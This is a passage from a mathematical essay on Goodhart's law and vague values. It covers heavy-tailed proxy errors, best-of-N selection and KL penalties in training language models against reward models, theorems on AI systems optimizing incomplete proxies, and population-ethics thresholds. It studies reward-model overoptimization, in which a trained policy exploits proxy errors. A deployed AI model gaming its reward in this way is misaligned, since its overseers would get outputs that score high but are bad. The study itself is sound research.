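Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give conditions under which this becomes complete. Let $V$ be the true value of an option and $X$ the error in its score, and select options whose total $X + V$ is at least $t$ (here a threshold and not a sharpening). The error and the true value must be independent, and the true value must have a finite mean. The error must be "subexponential", which means that for two independent draws $X_1$ and $X_2$,

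$$\lim_{x\to\infty} \frac{\Pr(X_1 + X_2 > x)}{\Pr(X > x)} = 2.$$

In words, when the sum of two draws is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. Finally, the tail of the true value must be lighter than the tail of the error by more than a linear factor, so that for some $p > 1$

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{t^p \Pr(V > t)}{\Pr(X > t)} = 0.$$

Under these conditions, $E[V \mid X + V \ge t]$ tends to $E[V]$ as the threshold $t$ rises, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields options no better than average.

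The proof compares options with different true values $v$. An option passes the threshold $t$ if its error is at least $t - v$. When $t is very large and $v$ is ordinary, this is about as likely as an error of at least $t$, because the tail probability of a heavy-tailed error barely changes between $t - v$ and $t$. Passing the threshold therefore gives almost no information about $v$. The remaining cases are too rare to matter. Subexponential errors make it unlikely that error and true value are both moderately large, and the condition on the tails makes it unlikely that the true value alone reaches the threshold.

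Light tails lead to the opposite result. If $\Pr(X > t+1)/\Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero, as it does for normal errors, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the selected options grows without limit.

For sharpenings, the shared part $C$ corresponds to the true value and $A_s$ to the error. Selecting on $V_s$ leaves $A_t$ at its average, so the rival score depends on how selection changes $C$. If enjoyment has a much heavier tail than health, optimizing $s$ hard enough brings the rival score back to average. The tail of achievement doesn't affect this result, but it does affect how good the best plan under $t$ would have been.

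How well the chosen plan does under the other sharpening can therefore depend on which one we optimize. If achievement has a light tail and health has no upper limit, optimizing $t$ selects plans with excellent health scores, which also do well under $s$. Optimizing $s$, however, can leave the people who care about achievement with an average plan.

Strict selection can make the goal worse even when measure and goal are highly correlated. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate an example in which the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution. The correlation between measure and goal is above 0.9999. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected options first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to what it was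 without selection. When selection keeps only a top fraction between 1 in 256 and 1 in a million, measure and goal are negatively correlated among the remaining options. For discrepancies of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that even a correlation of 0.99 does not justify selecting fewer than the top 14%. In the normal model, the same correlation would justify any amount of selection.

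Exponential tails fall between the cases that the two theorems cover. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes them for "best-of-$N$" selection, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper assumes that the true value has an upper limit and that the error is independent of it. As $N$ grows, the expected true value of the chosen answer approaches that limit if the errors are normal. It levels off between the average and the limit if the errors have an exponential tail, and falls back to the average if their tails are heavier.

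Their simulations separate the effect of the tail from that of correlation. They tried six correlations, with $N$ up to 512, and used Student's $t$-distributions, which have heavier tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, the true value rose and then fell as $N$ grew, at every correlation. A higher correlation moved the turning point and made the fall smaller, but didn't prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true value was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. So a list of a few hundred options can look safe even when a list of a billion would not be.

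Heavy tails also inflate the chosen option's own score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the chance of a score above $x$ falls roughly like $e^{-x^\theta}$, the expected maximum of $n$ scores grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, and that this bound is tight. For normal scores, $\theta$ is 2, and going from a thousand options to a million raises the maximum by about half. For $\theta = 0.5$, the same step roughly quadruples it. A very high own score may therefore be due more to the tail than to the option.

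### Staying close to ordinary options

A natural precaution is to penalize options that differ too much from ordinary ones. Developers who train a language model to score well on a reward model commonly penalize KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have shifted from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail.

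The construction assigns probability $c/t$ to outputs that score above some very high $t$ and barely changes the relative probabilities of the other outputs. This raises the expected reward by at least about $c$. The KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows, because in a heavy tail such outputs were not that improbable under the original model. The trained model is then nearly identical to the original and, apart from a vanishing fraction of its outputs, no more useful, yet its expected reward can be arbitrarily high. This part of the argument does not assume that error and true value are independent.

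This result shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps the expected reward finite under the heavy tails they study, and in their experiments it also kept the proxy closer to the reward it stood for. Such a penalty can keep a search under $s$ away from extreme scores, but it cannot make the search select for achievement.

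### Five degrees of loss

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" for a return to average, whereas *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reserves the word for cases where the expected value of the goal falls without limit. For a vague value, it helps to distinguish five things that can be true of the chosen option under a rival sharpening.

| Result under the rival sharpening | What is enough to produce it |
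|---|---|
| Lower than the own score | Any correlation below 1 in the normal model |
| Short of the rival's best | Any correlation below 1 in the normal model |
| Average | Zero correlation between normal scores, or a heavy-tailed separate part even at a high correlation |
| Worse than the status quo | Top options under one sharpening that are below average under the other |
| Disastrous | The same opposition in a stronger form, and a list that contains disasters |

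These results are expected values. At $r = 0$, half of all chosen plans will be below average under $t$ by luck alone, as would half of all randomly picked plans. The table also assumes that the status quo is about as good as the average option. That is reasonable for a language model, where "average" means the typical output of the original model, but much less so for a town. If most ways of rearranging the town's budget would be worse than the present one, an average plan is a serious loss, and heavy tails alone can produce that loss.

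When the parts are independent, selection under $s$ cannot push the expected rival score below average, however heavy the tails. At any fixed level of enjoyment, a plan passes the threshold only if its health score is high enough, and requiring a minimum health score cannot lower the average health score. This holds at every level of enjoyment, so it holds for the selected plans as a whole. Average achievement does not change, so the expected rival score cannot fall.

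A formula that Gui and colleagues use shows what a worse result requires, without assuming independence. Rank all options by $V_s$, and let $Q(u)$ be the average rival score of options at quantile $u$ of that ranking, so that $u = 0.99$ means better than 99% of options. The expected rival score of the best of $N$ is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

For $N = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $N$ grows, the weight moves to the top of the ranking, and at $N = 64$ about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. If $Q$ never falls, more search never makes the result worse. A strong search can end below average only if $Q$ is below average near the top, meaning that the options $s$ ranks highest are worse under $t$ than options drawn at random.

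When sharpenings are negatively correlated across the whole list, the plan chosen under one tends to score badly under its rival, $t$. At $r = -0.9$, only about six plans in a million would score lower under $t$ than the chosen plan is expected to. Whether that is a disaster depends on how bad the worst plans are. Scarce resources are a common cause of negative correlation, since money spent on enjoyment can't be spent on achievement.

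The opposition can also occur only at the top of the list, where an overall correlation won't reveal it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy between measure and goal averages zero at every level of the goal and has constant variance, and the correlation between the two can be arbitrarily close to 1. But the discrepancy has a slightly heavier tail where the goal is worse, so the most extreme measurements come from terrible options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

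Even normally distributed errors can do this if their spread varies between options. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the noise was largest for options with low true value, and best-of-$N$ selection did worse than random choice. A large spread makes very high scores so much more likely that it outweighs the advantage of a high true value. In one of the cases where this happened, the score still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. The town's equivalent would be a set of reckless plans that are bad for health and achievement but whose effects on enjoyment range from misery to ecstasy. A search for the most enjoyable plan would pick one that leads to ecstasy, despite the harm to health and achievement.

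Dependence can also do milder harm. Kwa and colleagues describe a true value that follows a standard normal distribution, with normal errors of variance 4 when it lies between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. Independent normal errors would let selection raise the true value without bound, but here it approaches a finite limit. They give this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the best among options with equally noisy scores.

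### Tails or dependence in practice

The available evidence suggests that dependence is the more common problem. Kwa and colleagues had the reward model Starling 7B score 16,000 responses from a language model, and the scores looked roughly normal. That suggests light-tailed errors, although a sample can't rule out rare extremes. Yet Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimizing small reward models too hard lowers true quality, which wouldn't happen if the errors were independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because outputs with large errors also tend to be bad.

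Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. With one of these models, InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than picking at random. The study compared scores with correctness, which is a matter of fact, so its results don't show how often two sharpenings of a vague value oppose each other.

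The shape of the scores alone does not reveal the problem. Hsu, Lei and Chen's *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the tail of the proxy's scores to decide how strongly to select. Gui and colleagues did not test that method, but they found that the spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where a limit on $N$ would help. The problem depends on how the top options score by the other standard. Measuring that usually requires answers that someone has checked, but a town with two written-out sharpenings can take its top thousand plans under $s$ and score them under $t$. This check covers only the plans the search has already found.

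## Limited resources: when the best option under one sharpening is bad under another

When a budget is fully allocated, more of one good means less of another. Two sharpenings can therefore rank two plans in opposite orders, even though more of any good makes a plan better under both.

### A budget of ten and two goods

Suppose the town has 10 units of money to divide between enjoyment and achievement. Call the two amounts $x$ and $y$. Two sharpenings of welfare weight them a little differently:

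$$V_s = 0.6x + 0.4y, \qquad V_t = 0.4x + 0.6y.$$

Under $s$, a unit of money always does more good when it goes to enjoyment, however much enjoyment already gets. The best plan therefore spends all 10 units on enjoyment. Its own score is 6 and its rival score is 4. The best plan under $t$ spends everything on achievement and scores 6 there, so the shortfall is 2, and the chosen plan keeps two thirds of the best score. (Percentages like this one take a town that spends nothing as the zero point. They survive a change of unit but not a change of zero.)

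The two sharpenings agree about most comparisons. If we picked plans at random from everything the town can afford, including plans that leave money unspent, the correlation between their scores under $s$ and $t$ would be 0.79, because spending more usually raises both. But a search for the best plan doesn't stop while there is money left. Among plans that spend all 10 units, $y$ equals $10 - x$, and the scores become

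$$V_s = 4 + 0.2x, \qquad V_t = 6 - 0.2x.$$

Every gain under $s$ is now an equal loss under $t$, so the correlation is −1. The reassuring correlation of 0.79 is across all the plans the town could choose, but the search ends among plans where the relationship is reversed. This can happen without heavy tails or strange options.

A small difference in weights can completely change which plan is best while barely affecting the scores. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best plan under $s$ still spends everything on enjoyment and the best plan under $t$ spends everything on achievement, but each plan gets 96% of the best possible score under the other sharpening. The loss can be much larger under a third sharpening. Let $u$ count only the scarcer good, so that $V_u = \min(x, y)$. On this view, a life needs both enjoyment and achievement, and goes only as well as the one it has less of. An even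 split gets the best possible score under $u$, which is 5, while the plan that is best under $s$ scores 0, the same as spending nothing.

Multiplying the two goods would also give that plan a score of zero. *No easy eutopia*, an essay on what a near-ideal future would require, treats the value of the future as a product of many factors and points out that mostly-great futures are then rare, even among futures that do well on average across the factors.

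The all-or-nothing plans are a consequence of linear value. Suppose instead that both goods have diminishing returns, and replace $x$ and $y$ in the first two sharpenings by their square roots. To find the best plan under $s$, the town moves money towards whichever good gains more from the next unit, and stops when the gains are equal:

$$\frac{0.6}{2\sqrt{x}} = \frac{0.4}{2\sqrt{y}}.$$

This makes $\sqrt{x}$ 1.5 times $\sqrt{y}$, so $x$ is 2.25 times $y$ and the budget splits into about 6.9 for $x$ and 3.1 for $y$. Under $t$, this plan scores 2.11 out of a possible 2.28, or 92%. Under the sharpening that counts only the scarcer good, it scores 3.1 out of 5.

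The share of the rival sharpening's best score that the chosen plan keeps depends on which of the two sharpenings has diminishing returns. The next table gives this share.

| Sharpening that the town optimizes | Linear rival | Square-root rival |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67% | 55% |
| Square-root | 77% | 92% |

When the optimized sharpening has diminishing returns, the best plan splits the money between enjoyment and achievement. Diminishing returns in the rival alone make a one-sided plan score worse under the rival, because the last few units of enjoyment add little value there, while the first few units of achievement would have added a lot.

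### Features that a sharpening omits

In the extreme case, a sharpening gives some good no weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens in this case for a model with any number of goods. A state of the world is a list of features, each with a lower bound. The true utility function $U$ and a cost function $C$ both increase with every feature, and only states with $C \le 0$ are possible. The designers give an AI system a proxy that increases with some of the features and does not depend on the rest, and the system gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

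Their first theorem states that if this process settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. The proof is short. Suppose that the final state is $s^*$ and that an omitted feature $k$ is still above its lower bound. Reduce it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The proxy score does not change, but the cost falls, which frees some resources. Use them to raise a feature $j$ that the proxy does count by a small amount $\delta$. The new state is

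$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j,$$

where $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of each feature. It is possible and has a higher proxy score than $s^*$, so $s^*$ was not the optimum after all.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. Utility is the sum of four features, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so the proxy includes only those two. If no feature can fall below zero, maximizing the proxy puts revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total utility of 14.1. An even division would give each feature 5, for a total of 20. In their simulation, total utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

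Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving a feature to its minimum isn't always bad, since the feature may matter little or its minimum may be tolerable. They therefore add a condition called compactness. For every utility level, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and have at least that utility must be closed and bounded when the features' lower bounds are ignored. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the cost limit or is bad.

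A second theorem shows that compactness is necessary and sufficient for every incomplete proxy to be dangerous. If compactness holds, then for any level of utility, however terrible, optimizing the proxy will push utility below that level when the lower bound on an omitted feature is low enough. If compactness fails, there is some incomplete proxy for which this isn't guaranteed. Diminishing returns are enough to produce compactness when utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each feature and cost keeps rising at some minimum rate. Diminishing returns here means that the utility gained per unit of cost never rises as a feature grows, and tends to zero.

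### Conditions that need no scale

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. His example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below zero, and $2^x + 2^y$ can be at most 20, so each further unit of a feature uses up twice as much of that limit as the one before. True utility is $x + y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Optimizing the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Total utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 units of each feature, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 2 units of each.

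Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only one of them leads to harm. The theorem guarantees harm if the lower bounds are low enough, and in this example they aren't.

The condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we squeeze $x + y$ into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. The ranking of states doesn't change, and optimizing happiness still ends in the same corner, below the starting point of 3 and 3, but compactness now fails. Neth argues that a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

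Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that every state with the highest possible true utility have at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy drives all omitted features to their minimum, so under this condition it never reaches a best state.

Actual Balance compares the outcome with the starting point. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Optimizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might gain overall by publishing many more papers that are slightly less significant. But if the papers have no significance, the department's research is worse than before, no matter how many it publishes.

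The three conditions require different amounts of structure in the value that serves as the standard:

| Condition | What follows from optimizing an incomplete proxy | What the standard must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Unlimited harm, if lower bounds are low enough | A numerical scale, up to the choice of unit and zero |
| Actual Balance | A result worse than the starting point | A ranking of states, possibly with gaps |
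| Minimal Balance | A result short of the best | Only which states are best |

Neth presents the argument in terms of true utility, but the proofs don't depend on that utility being true, so we can replace the proxy with a sharpening $s$ and true utility with an admissible rival $t$. If $s$ counts only enjoyment, optimizing it drives achievement to its minimum. Under Minimal Balance, every plan that is best under $t$ includes some achievement, so the chosen plan has a shortfall under $t$. If Actual Balance also holds, the chosen plan is worse than the status quo under $t$.

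The two weaker conditions suit vague values because sharpenings often have no common scale. Stretching the scores under $t$, or squeezing them between limits, changes the sizes of the losses but can't turn a result that is worse than the status quo into a better one. With happiness as $s$ and the sum of happiness and beauty as $t$, the result in Neth's example falls about 2.4 short of the best total, 6.64. Neth calls this shortfall the "ideal proxy loss" and calls the loss relative to the starting point the "actual proxy loss". The actual proxy loss is 1.75 for the person who started at 3 and 3, and −0.25, a gain, for the one who started at 2 and 2.

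Even when Actual Balance holds under $t$, the chosen plan is not determinately worse than the status quo, because $s$ ranks it above everything else. The theorem also implies nothing about a town that optimizes the sum instead, because the sum omits no feature. That town ends up with 3.32 units of each feature and keeps 78% of the best score under the sharpening that counts only happiness.

People use proxies partly because they can't measure everything that matters. That reason doesn't apply if the town has written out both sharpenings and can score any plan under either. Neth's suggestion to stop optimizing when things get worse then raises a different problem, because things may start getting worse at different points under the two sharpenings.

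### When every sharpening counts every feature

The town could reply that a sharpening of welfare that ignores achievement isn't admissible. If achievement clearly contributes to how well a life goes, its weight can't be zero, just as the donor's rate couldn't be zero. The theorem then no longer applies, but achievement can still get no money. In the linear example, the best option under $s$ spent nothing on achievement even though $s$ gave it a weight of 0.4.

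Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's "sensitivity" as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At the best state under a given sharpening, all features above their lower bounds have the same sensitivity. Otherwise the town could gain by shifting resources from a less sensitive feature to a more sensitive one. A feature stays at its lower bound only if its sensitivity there is no higher than that of the others.

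Under linear value, the sensitivity of achievement stays at 0.4 and that of enjoyment at 0.6, so achievement gets nothing. Under square-root value, the sensitivity of achievement rises without limit as spending on it approaches zero, so every good with a positive weight gets some money. Weaker diminishing returns may not guarantee this. If each good is worth the logarithm of one plus the amount spent, with weights of 0.95 for enjoyment and 0.05 for achievement, all 10 units still go to enjoyment.

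For square-root value, we can calculate exactly how much a rival keeps. Let the optimized sharpening have weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and the rival have weights $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The best plan under the first divides the budget in proportion to $w_i^2$, and the share of the rival's best score that it keeps is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

The share doesn't depend on the size of the budget. If every sharpening gives every good some weight, the share is above zero, but it can be small. The table compares it with the share under linear value, for two goods and a rival sharpening that reverses their weights.

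| Weights under $s$ | Share kept, linear value | Share kept, square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 67% | 92% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 43% | 72% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 25% | 47% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 11% | 22% |

So a rival sharpening loses little when every admissible sharpening has returns that diminish steeply near zero and the weights do not differ too much. If usage of "welfare" limits the weights to between 0.4 and 0.6, the town can optimize any admissible sharpening and keep at least 92% of the maximum under every other. If usage allows weights from 0.1 to 0.9, a rival may keep as little as 22%, even with diminishing returns.

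These calculations also assume that more of each feature is an improvement under every sharpening. For some vague values, more of a feature is an improvement under some admissible sharpenings but not others.

### A vague threshold for adding a life

*The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) starts from the intuition that adding a person with a good life is neither good nor bad in itself, provided nobody else gains or loses. If a couple decide for some unimportant reason not to have a child, few people would think they have done something wrong. Governments also face the question of whether adding a person makes the world better, because even a tax system affects how easily couples can find a home, and therefore when they have children.

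Critical-level utilitarianism gives an exact answer. It sets a threshold $c$ and assigns a world the value

$$V_c = \sum_i (w_i - c),$$

where $w_i$ is the lifetime welfare of person $i$. Adding a person above the threshold makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse.

Broome argues that our intuitions don't fit any exact threshold at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. If the threshold is lower than a very good life, it would be worth making existing people somewhat worse off to create a person who is above it. If it is higher than a modestly good life, it would be worth making existing people worse off to prevent a modestly good life. But if every pair of worlds could be ranked, there would have to be exactly one threshold for adding a given person to a given world. There couldn't be two, because the person's life would be better at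 the higher one, so the two resulting worlds couldn't be equally good.

Broome therefore gives up the assumption that every pair of worlds can be ranked, and considers a band of thresholds instead of a single one. One world is better than another only if it is better for every threshold in the band. This idea goes back to Derek Parfit. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed it into a family of incomplete rankings in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (1996).

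In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome holds instead that there is a single threshold but its location is vague. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, explains this view in supervaluationist terms, with each admissible threshold as a sharpening of "better". One of his examples compares a world of two people, at welfare levels 30 and 40, with a world of 102 people, all at level 3. At a threshold of 1, the small world scores 68 and the large one 204. At a threshold of 3, they score 64 and 0.

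Vagueness also helps Broome with a dilemma. If the threshold is zero, the level at which a life is neutral for the person who lives it, the theory implies Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. A higher threshold avoids this, but Bykvist (2007) points out that if the threshold is the level of a fairly good life, a population of miserable lives can be better than a much larger population of good ones. Broome replies that there is no precise cut-off between the two dangers.

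Rabinowicz prefers to say that some worlds are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. On his account, one world is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher. A range of thresholds can then represent a range of permissible rankings, and calculations using that range give the same results.

The comparison can depend on how ties at the ends of the range are treated. Suppose that all thresholds from 0 to 2 are admissible, including 2 itself, and that someone adds a life with a welfare of exactly 2. The larger world is better under every threshold except 2, where the two worlds are equal. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) shows that two theories often treated as equivalent disagree about such a case. In the first, a world must be at least as good under every threshold, and the larger world counts as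 better. In the second, a world must be better under every threshold, and the two worlds count as not comparable. "Determinately better" corresponds to the second theory.

### Dividing 1,000 units among any number of people

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, study a planner who has a fixed amount of one resource, shares it equally and decides only how many people there will be. Suppose that there are 1,000 units for $N$ people and that each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their share. Someone with a single unit then has a welfare of zero. The value of the world is

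$$V_c(N) = N\left[\ln\frac{1000}{N} - c\right].$$

An extra person contributes the amount by which their own welfare exceeds the threshold, but also makes everyone else's share slightly smaller. With logarithmic welfare, these small losses add up to one unit of welfare, however many people there are. Adding people therefore raises the total until the newcomer's welfare is only 1 above the threshold. Setting the derivative to zero gives the same condition:

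$$\ln\frac{1000}{N} - c - 1 = 0.$$

At the optimum, everyone has welfare $c + 1$ and contributes 1 to the total, so the value of the best world equals its population, $1000\,e^{-(c+1)}$.

| Threshold that the planner optimizes | People | Welfare of each | Value at $c = 0$ | Value at $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 1 | 368 | −368 |
| 1 | 135 | 2 | 270 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 | 150 | 50 |

A planner who optimizes at a threshold of 0 creates 368 people. At a threshold of 2, each of these lives counts as a loss of 1, so the world is worse than an empty one. A planner who optimizes at a threshold of 2 creates a world of 50 people, which scores 41% of the maximum at a threshold of 0.

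These two sharpenings are easier to compare than most because they use the same unit of welfare and an empty world scores zero under both. The negative score is therefore not an artefact of the scale.

The rule for other thresholds follows directly. Suppose that the planner optimizes at $a$ and someone judges the result at $b$. Everyone has a welfare of $a + 1$, so each person contributes $1 - (b - a)$ to the rival score. That is negative exactly when $b$ is more than 1 above $a$. Writing $d$ for $b - a$, the rival score as a fraction of the rival's best is

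$$(1 - d)\,e^{d}.$$

If the thresholds differ by 0.1 in either direction, the chosen world still keeps more than 99%. It keeps 82% if the rival threshold is half a unit higher, and nothing if the rival threshold is a full unit higher. As the rival threshold gets lower, the fraction approaches zero but never becomes negative.

The losses are asymmetric because modest lives can lower a world's total, while missing lives only fail to raise it. Optimizing at a low threshold produces many modest lives, and each of them subtracts from the total at a higher threshold. Optimizing at a high threshold produces a few very good lives, and each of them adds even more at a lower threshold, so the world of 50 people scores 50 at $c = 2$ and 150 at $c = 0$. By the lower standard, that world lacks the value that 318 more people would have added, but their absence can't push its total below zero. The low-threshold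 world therefore falls 418 short of the best total at $c = 2$, while the high-threshold world falls 218 short at $c = 0$.

None of this makes 2 the right threshold. With 100 people, each has a welfare of 2.3, and the world scores 230 at a threshold of 0 and 30 at a threshold of 2, which are 63% and 61% of the best possible scores at those thresholds. This population would be a compromise if 0 and 2 were the only admissible thresholds. If all thresholds between them are admissible too, it is the best option at a threshold of 1.3, and every population from 50 to 368 is best at some admissible threshold. Which of these the planner may choose then depends on the rule for choosing under indeterminate values.

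Some comparisons remain determinate. At every threshold from 0 to 2, a world of 400 people is worse than a world of 368, and a world of 30 is worse than a world of 50. The world of 50 is also determinately better than an empty one, but the world of 368 is not, even though it is the best possible world under an admissible sharpening. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single exact ranking of outcomes as their objective. It gives Broome's vague threshold as one plausible example of an objective that leaves some comparisons open.

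Steep diminishing returns protected every good in the square-root example, but they don't here, even though welfare has diminishing returns in resources under both thresholds and both count everyone's welfare. The sharpenings differ on whether a life with a welfare of 1 improves the world, and the search under the lower threshold produces a world full of such lives.

More resources would not help. Blackorby and colleagues show that for critical-level theories, the best population size is proportional to the resource. With a million units instead of a thousand, a planner using a threshold of 0 creates about 368,000 people, each still with a welfare of 1, and all the percentages stay the same.

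The example depends on its invented range of thresholds. Vallentyne, in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, describes Broome's threshold as vague but positive, which would exclude zero. Raising the lower end of the range to 0.5 doesn't change the outcome much. The best world at a threshold of 0.5 has 223 people with a welfare of 1.5 each, and it scores −112 at a threshold of 2.

The shape of the welfare curve matters more. The figure of 1 in the rule comes from the logarithm. Suppose instead that a person with $z$ units has a welfare of $10 - 10/z$, which is still zero at one unit but never exceeds 10. The best population is then 500 at a threshold of 0, with a welfare of 5 each, and 400 at a threshold of 2, with a welfare of 6 each. At a threshold of 2, the world of 500 scores 1,500, about 94% of the best possible 1,600. At a threshold of 0, the world of 400 scores 2,400, or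 96% of the best possible 2,500. Both losses are small because at each optimum everyone's welfare is 4 or 5 above the threshold that the planner used, and the thresholds differ by only 2.

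## What agreement about ordinary cases rules out, and what it leaves open

The donor's range of rates and the planner's range of thresholds were invented. For a real vague value, the limits come from cases where people clearly agree that the word applies or that it doesn't. Most of these cases are familiar, because people settle how a word applies by using it. Usage settles much less about options nobody has encountered, which are the ones a strong search adds to the list.

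### From familiar cases to extreme ones

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander (2018) imagines a child learning the word "happy". Her parents tell her that a millionaire with a loving family must be very happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain must be very sad. After enough examples like these, she can use the word. But the examples don't determine whether happiness consists of life satisfaction or positive emotion, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither.

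Surveys rank countries differently depending on how they ask about happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report positive emotion, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are. One learner might therefore put Finland's happiness at 5 and Costa Rica's at 4, while another puts Costa Rica at 5 and Finland at 4.5. Both would agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. Alexander suggests that two such people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that their concepts differ. Someone who finds both readings acceptable has a vague concept with at least two sharpenings.

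A finite set of points always lies on many different curves, and curves that agree at those points can take wildly different values elsewhere. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply this to theories of wellbeing in *No easy eutopia*, which belongs to Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025). For a small example, let $z$ be the intensity of someone's pleasures, on a scale where everyday life runs from 0 to 3, and take two ways of scoring that person's life:

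$$V_s(z) = z, \qquad V_t(z) = z - 0.01\,z(z-1)(z-2)(z-3).$$

For intensities between 0 and 3, the two scores never differ by more than 0.01. At an intensity of 5, $s$ is 5 and $t$ is 3.8. At 10, $s$ is 10 and $t$ is −40.4, as if overwhelming pleasure ruined a life.

Clear connections limit this freedom. If more pleasure clearly never makes a life worse, then $V_t$ is not admissible. If we also require that returns never increase, functions that match $V_s$ from 0 to 3 can give an intensity of 10 any score between 3 and 10. This disagreement causes no shortfall here, because 10 is the best intensity, or tied for best, under all of these functions. Sharpenings that assign different scores cause a shortfall only if they also disagree about which direction is an improvement, or about how to trade one good for another.

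When sharpenings do differ, searching for high scores makes things worse. The search picks the highest-scoring option, and scores can vary most where usage constrains them least. Suppose that scores under $s$ are normally distributed with the same mean for familiar and unfamiliar options, but with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar options and 3 for unfamiliar ones. On average, the best of a thousand familiar options will then score about 3.2 above the mean, while the best of only ten unfamiliar options will score about 4.6 above it. The higher score is correct under $s$, so there is no estimation error. But whatever made it so high may be exactly what is valued differently under other sharpenings.

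Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to artificial minds in a 2025 book. In Hanson's paraphrase (*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, 2025), one of the book's core claims is that knowing what shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. The same claim about sharpenings would be too strong, because clear connections still hold outside the familiar range.

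### The domain of validity

Steiner suggests two ways to mark the boundary of the "domain of validity", the region where a person's preferences can be trusted. One is to attach a warning to each model, as with Newtonian mechanics, which becomes unreliable at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. The other is to keep many models and trust them where they broadly agree.

The incentive to leave this region can be strong. Steiner imagines ten models of one person's taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The meal's average rating is 101.8, far higher than the average of 10 for a meal that every model rates 10.

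Optimizing a single model picked at random seems safer when the menu has only one strange meal, since only one model in ten would lead us to choose it. But a long enough menu might contain a different strange meal for each model. Whichever model we optimize, we would then get a meal that scores 2 on the other nine, even if the menu also includes one that scores 8 on all ten.

A rating of 1,000 out of 10 exceeds the scale. If the tenth model could give at most 10, the strange meal would average 2.8 and lose to the meal that all ten rate 8. If we optimized the tenth model alone, we would still choose the strange meal, by 10 to 8. Limiting scores therefore keeps one model from dominating an average, but doesn't prevent a one-sided choice when we optimize that model alone.

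Agreement does offer real protection if it covers the whole list. Suppose that two sharpenings, measured on a common scale, differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every available option. Then

$$V_t(x_t) \le V_s(x_t) + \varepsilon \le V_s(x_s) + \varepsilon \le V_t(x_s) + 2\varepsilon,$$

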